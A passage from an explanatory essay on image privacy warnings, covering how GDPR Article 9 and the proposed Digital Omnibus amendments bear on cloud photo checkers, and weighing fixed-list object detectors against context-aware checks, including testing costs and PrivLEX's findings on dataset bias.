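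The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so the woman can send the picture to her sister without considering Article 9. A company that checks her photo on its servers has no such exemption. If its program records that she probably takes a certain medicine, the company is probably processing health data. It could ask for her explicit consent, but that wouldn't cover her friend.

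In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier leaked draft would have limited most of the GDPR's special protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. The statement "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gives the example of a courier company that tracks work phones and notices that an employee often visits a clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company could have kept its conclusion on file and used it in decisions about promotion.

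The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). However, the published version adds exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). One would allow companies to process such data to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards. Depending on the final wording, it might make a cloud-based photo checker easier to run lawfully.

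None of this is law yet, so the court's broad reading of Article 9 still stands. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the package as a proposal in its coverage collected under *Digitaler Omnibus*.

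### The case for simple flags

Given these difficulties, a designer might reasonably build a much simpler program that warns only about a short list of objects. Such a program needs no information about the recipient or the user's history, and a small detector can run on a phone.

A detector of individual categories is also far easier to test than a context-aware system. With 500 photos for each of 24 categories, a team needs 12,000 photos to estimate the detector's recall in every category, usually to within about 4 percentage points. Testing every pair as thoroughly would take 138,000 photos, and every triple more than a million. A company can publish a figure such as "finds 95% of passports", and anyone with enough pictures of passports can check it, whereas a claim that a program "understands context" is much harder to check.

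Users can learn what a fixed list covers. If the program warns about bank cards but not street signs, a careful user knows to check for street signs herself. A VLM's answer may change with the wording of the prompt, so she can't easily tell what she still has to check.

Programs with readable weights have some of the same advantages. *PrivLEX* (2026) detects concepts drawn from law, such as biometric information or a work environment, and weights each one by how much it counts towards "private". The weights showed that PrivacyAlert is biased towards nudity, while VISPR covers a wider range of objects. In VISPR, a workplace is commonly public when empty and private when people are in it, probably because of the rule that any visible person makes an image private, rather than because of context. A designer might never have noticed the difference in a less transparent program.

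A list of attributes that trigger a privacy warning has to stay short, because with all 67 VISPR attributes on it, nearly every photo of a person would trigger one. A short list of passports, bank cards, signatures and medicine would catch some of the things people worry about most, but it would miss the scrubs, lanyard and street that together identify a hospital worker.

A designer could use the list as a minimum and add a contextual check. The important choice is whether that check can only add warnings or can also cancel them. If it can only add them, a mistake about context can't suppress the list's warning about a passport, but the user gets false alarms from both the list and the check. If it can also cancel them, the woman can send her sister the medicine photo without interruption, but the program has to be right about who the recipient is and what she will do with the picture. A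 mistake could expose something that the list alone would have caught.
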